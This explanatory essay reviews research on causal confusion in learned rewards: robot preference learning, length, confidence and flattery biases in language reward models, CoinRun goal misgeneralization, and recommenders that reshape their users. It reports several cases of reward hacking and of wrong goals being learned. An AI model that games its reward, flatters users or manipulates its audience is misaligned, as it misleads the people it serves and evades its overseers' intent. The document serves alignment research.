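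Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that scores highest, so it tends to find behaviour that the learned reward scores too highly. Kirk and Krueger note that a reward model will almost certainly have to score unfamiliar behaviour, because developers usually want the policy to do things that are not in the recordings. Otherwise they could train the policy to imitate the recordings.

### Robot rewards learned from comparisons

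In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed the feeding error in a simulated feeding task. Their other main tasks were Reacher, in which a robot arm has to touch a target, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward, so the labels contained no human error. For each task, the researchers trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The table shows the results with the largest dataset, 52,326 comparisons.

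| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that reinforcement learning successfully optimized the learned reward, which in each task was higher for the policy that did worse. The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast because high speed and high reward were slightly correlated in the recordings.

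Adding comparisons helped much more in feeding than in scratching. Between the smallest dataset, which had 780 comparisons, and the largest, success rose from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding but only from zero to 1.3% in scratching. The increase in comparisons also overstates the increase in recorded behaviour. Each dataset compares every possible pair of its recorded attempts, so the largest has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only about eight times as many attempts (324 rather than 40).

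Tien and colleagues found that removing joint angles and velocities from the reward model's input in Reacher drastically improved the policy. In feeding, removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the model was misusing a relevant one, the spoon's distance from the mouth. "Causal confusion" therefore describes the Reacher failure better than the feeding one. Errors in the preference labels made policies much worse while accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. One group of reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models trained on less data, which had 98.5% accuracy.

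Hiding a cause had the largest effect, and this test is the closest to Kirk and Krueger's argument. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, the policy succeeded in 97.3% of attempts when the reward model received all the relevant information, but in only 4.0% when the reward model could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward also could not observe the food, yet it succeeded in 99.0% of attempts. The reward model therefore needed information about the food to learn what the task was, even though a policy could do the task without it.

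A larger reward model did not reliably help. On one measure of distance between reward functions, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recorded behaviour (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced (0.707 against 0.598). Two attempted fixes also failed in preliminary tests. Penalising the policy for leaving familiar situations gave it another score to exploit, and performance remained poor after 50 rounds of adding comparisons of the policy's latest attempts.

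Kirk and Krueger discussed an earlier version of this work and warned against extending it to other settings. They thought it more likely that models generalise badly when they learn a hard task from limited data without pretraining. The study's details partly support this explanation. The standard reward network had just two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and success on the feeding task was still rising with more data. In HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right with the two larger datasets. Reward models for language are a better test because they start from large pretrained models.

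### Length, confidence and agreement in language reward models

These models have the problem too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard benchmark. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477. Padding doesn't change whether an answer is right, so an unbiased reward model should choose the padded and unpadded correct answers over the wrong one equally often.

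An older model did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded, which suggests it was rewarding length. Several newer models penalised padding so heavily that they chose a wrong answer over a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. All five models also preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers that began with an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer began that way, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

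People like some of these features, so a reward model that favours them may simply reflect human taste. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as jargon or vagueness. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so annotators' taste alone does not explain the models' choices. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to random guessing on the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, a benchmark that sets style against content.

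Several groups have tried causal remedies. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in correct answers as a known cue and tested a reward model designed to ignore it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits a reward model's internal features into causal and non-causal parts, and reports that this made rewards substantially less sensitive to length and to agreement with the user. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects an already trained reward model for five style cues, including length and the number of paragraphs.

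Fein and colleagues use a simpler correction. They find the direction p in the model's internal activations that separates, say, padded answers from concise ones, and subtract the part of each activation h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

This reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. It did not work well for the bias toward agreeing with the user, which no single direction captured. This exception is discouraging because flattery is harder to notice than length and more likely to do harm.

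### Removing one cue can strengthen another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that correcting one reward bias can replace it with another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on the scores of a leading reward model, with and without a length penalty.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
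| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed where they had been before reinforcement learning, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues attribute it to training pressure shifting from length to confidence. Admissions of doubt add words, and reward models already tend to score them lower. Shorter answers may also leave a model less room to recall facts before settling on an answer, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

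They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of recorded answers can certify such a repair, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer. The proof constructs four cases that look identical on the recorded answers and differ only in the language model that training starts from. After training, one is a clean success, one is a success that also introduces a new bias, one is a failure that has moved the bias, and one is an overcorrection. Imitation learning has a similar problem, since held-out loss can't show how a policy will behave once it acts.

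The gap also appeared with a published length correction. Across all prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest reward models now favoured short answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. The comparison within a prompt matters when a system picks the best of several answers.

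The theorem's constructive counterpart is that researchers can tell the four outcomes apart if they examine a model's answers after training and track other suspect features as well as the one they corrected. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all of this evidence.

### Whether scale improves reward models

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons, taken from users' votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They measured the models' loss on three kinds of test.

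Loss fell as a power law in the amount of data, at every model size, on answers with planted errors and on well-written answers that missed the question. On questions with definite answers, such as mathematics and programming, mainly the larger models improved this way. Tests of subjective preference showed no trend. Wang and colleagues found that models became more neutral about style as they grew, while some of the subjective tests rewarded style, so a better model could score worse.

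This is the best evidence that scale reduces the confusion of reward models, and it contrasts with the results from small robot networks, where more capacity did not reliably help. It also supports Kirk and Krueger's suspicion about Tien and colleagues' results. But the tests use fixed pairs of answers, so they can't show what happens under optimisation. Wang and colleagues used the model in reinforcement learning and reported gains of 4% to 8% on internal evaluations, but did not compare model sizes.

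### The coin at the end of the level

An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. The levels otherwise had 100,000 different layouts, so the agents had to learn general skills.

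The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and the agents had learned to go right.

Some agents touched the coin on the way, which makes the failure rate hard to interpret. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, and found that the trained agents hit the visible coin somewhat more often than that. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), measured a margin of only 3.63% for a standard agent and suggested that this margin may simply reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

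In further tests, the network that estimates the agent's future reward gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The agent was therefore following the rule "go right" rather than "go to the wall", although the value estimates were highest at the wall.

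Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and more randomisation helped further. If 2% of levels are randomised and an agent that always runs right misses the coin in half of them, it loses only 1% of its reward, but that can be enough for training to favour the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of the level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

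Other tasks needed more variety in training. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, agents trained with the cheese in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. They kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice was wrong, because training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

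To separate this failure from ordinary incompetence, Langosco and colleagues ask whether the pursuit of some goal explains an agent's path better than a fixed set of reactions does:

p_agent(path) > p_device(path).

If an agent's behaviour is goal-directed but earns a low reward, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, a method for estimating the probability that a path is goal-directed gave above 99.9% for a path to the goal's old position and about 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random.

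All these agents learned by interacting with their environments and received the correct reward, so the failure does not depend on offline training. Interaction cannot correct an error that never shows up during training, as with the earlier maze policies that practised under an unchanging wind.

### Which of two features a model learns

If two features fit the training data equally well, it would be useful to know in advance which one a model will learn. Experiments from 2026 tested this on text. In one case, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to distinguish Spanish passages of code from English passages of prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it classified the passages by language rather than by whether they were code.

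The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, with the correlation running in each direction, which made 1,326 contests. They then gave each feature a single number, its strength s, chosen so that the difference between two strengths predicts how decisively one feature wins:

average log-odds in favour of feature A over feature B ≈ s_A − s_B.

This works like the Elo ratings of chess players. If language had a strength of 5 and code a strength of 3, the predicted odds would be e², or about 7 to 1, in favour of language. Strengths fitted to all the other pairs correctly predicted the winner of a new pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% of the time for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

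Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness, flattery and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. This order matters for alignment because a classifier trained to detect flattery could easily learn to detect something else that happened to accompany it. The ranking mostly held in a model with 27 billion parameters, though harmfulness was relatively stronger there.

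Naming a feature in the prompt moved fine-tuned models towards using it in the large majority of cases, and with the larger model this worked even for lying. It hardly affected the probes. Reversing the direction of the correlation occasionally changed which feature prevailed, so a single number per feature doesn't fully account for the results.

These results call for some caution. A person designed the experiments and wrote the report, but AI tools ran many of the experiments and a language model wrote most of the passages. The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The experiments also tested classifiers rather than agents, and the training sets contained no exceptions to the correlation. In CoinRun, a few exceptions were enough to change what the agents learned.

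### Incentives to change the data

Kirk and Krueger also mention a subtler risk, that causal confusion leads a system to earn more reward in ways its designers did not intend. They cite *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which studies systems that change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by getting better at predicting clicks or by making its audience easier to predict. The incentive to change the audience is hidden if the system learns as though that incentive did not exist.

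One of their tests is a game in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. The agent cannot observe that move, and its designers want it to consider only the current round. The rewards are as follows.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds half a point in the current round whatever happened in the last one, so a short-sighted agent should always defect. Cooperating helps only by improving the next round.

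Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, nevertheless kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It did so because the agent's previous move was a confounder, affecting both its next move and its reward. Suppose the agent repeats its previous move 90% of the time. Its average reward is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 when it cooperates and 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4 when it defects. Cooperation looks better because it usually follows cooperation, which raises the reward for either move. Similarly, wearing shorts can seem to make people eat ice cream because sunny weather leads them to do both.

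The confused agent gets more reward over time than a short-sighted agent without the confusion. That is harmless in this game, but the same mechanism could reward a recommender for reshaping its users. Krueger and colleagues simulated such a recommender and trained it with a method that repeatedly copies the most successful of several learners. Users' interests and the mix of users changed faster than with ordinary training. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, the changes were larger only for those above 60% accuracy, so the better predictors caused the extra change.

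The copying method also selects learners over a longer period than the designers intended, so not all of this is causal confusion. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own influence, largely removed the problem in the simple tests but did not work for the recommender.

### Whether this is an alignment problem or a capability problem

Kirk and Krueger expected causal confusion to damage alignment more than capability. An obvious objection, which they nearly made themselves, is that a system competent enough to be dangerous must understand cause and effect and so would not be confused.

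This reply is strong when applied to knowledge of the world. An agent that is wrong about what its actions do will fail at its tasks, and training on the results will penalise the error. Richens and Everitt's theorem also supports the reply, because it shows that an agent that adapts well to enough changes must have a causal model of whatever affects its score.

But the theorem takes the score as given. An agent that reliably reached the right-hand end of every level would need an accurate model of walls, monsters and jumps, but it would still have the wrong goal. Its experience would not correct this, because the agent would keep succeeding by its own standard. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incapable agent can only cause accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

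The evidence on language models gives the claim some further support. Flattery and lying were weak features in the classifier experiments, and scale improved reward models most clearly where answers are definitely right or wrong. Developers can also check factual errors against an answer key, as Lamparth and colleagues did when the length penalty lowered accuracy, but they have no such key for consent.

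Greater capability might also make the problem easier to fix. The CoinRun agents had no concept of what their designers wanted and could not be told. A pretrained language model can follow an instruction that names the intended feature, and the larger model could do this for harder features. If that pattern continues, a more capable system would need less evidence to learn the intended goal, provided someone can state the goal and training does not reward a substitute for it.

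The commenter who expected some confusion even in a superintelligent system considered it a minor danger compared with others. As an example, the commenter said such a system might misjudge human consciousness and its moral value because it had no first-hand experience of human consciousness. Better prediction would not necessarily expose that mistake, since a system could forecast what people say and do very accurately and still be wrong about why they matter.

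The case for a greater effect on alignment is therefore plausible, but much of it has little to do with offline training. The CoinRun and Q-learning agents learned from the results of their own actions. Their failures came from ambiguous conditions and an unobserved past move. A developer who replaced offline data with more interaction would still have to deal with both.
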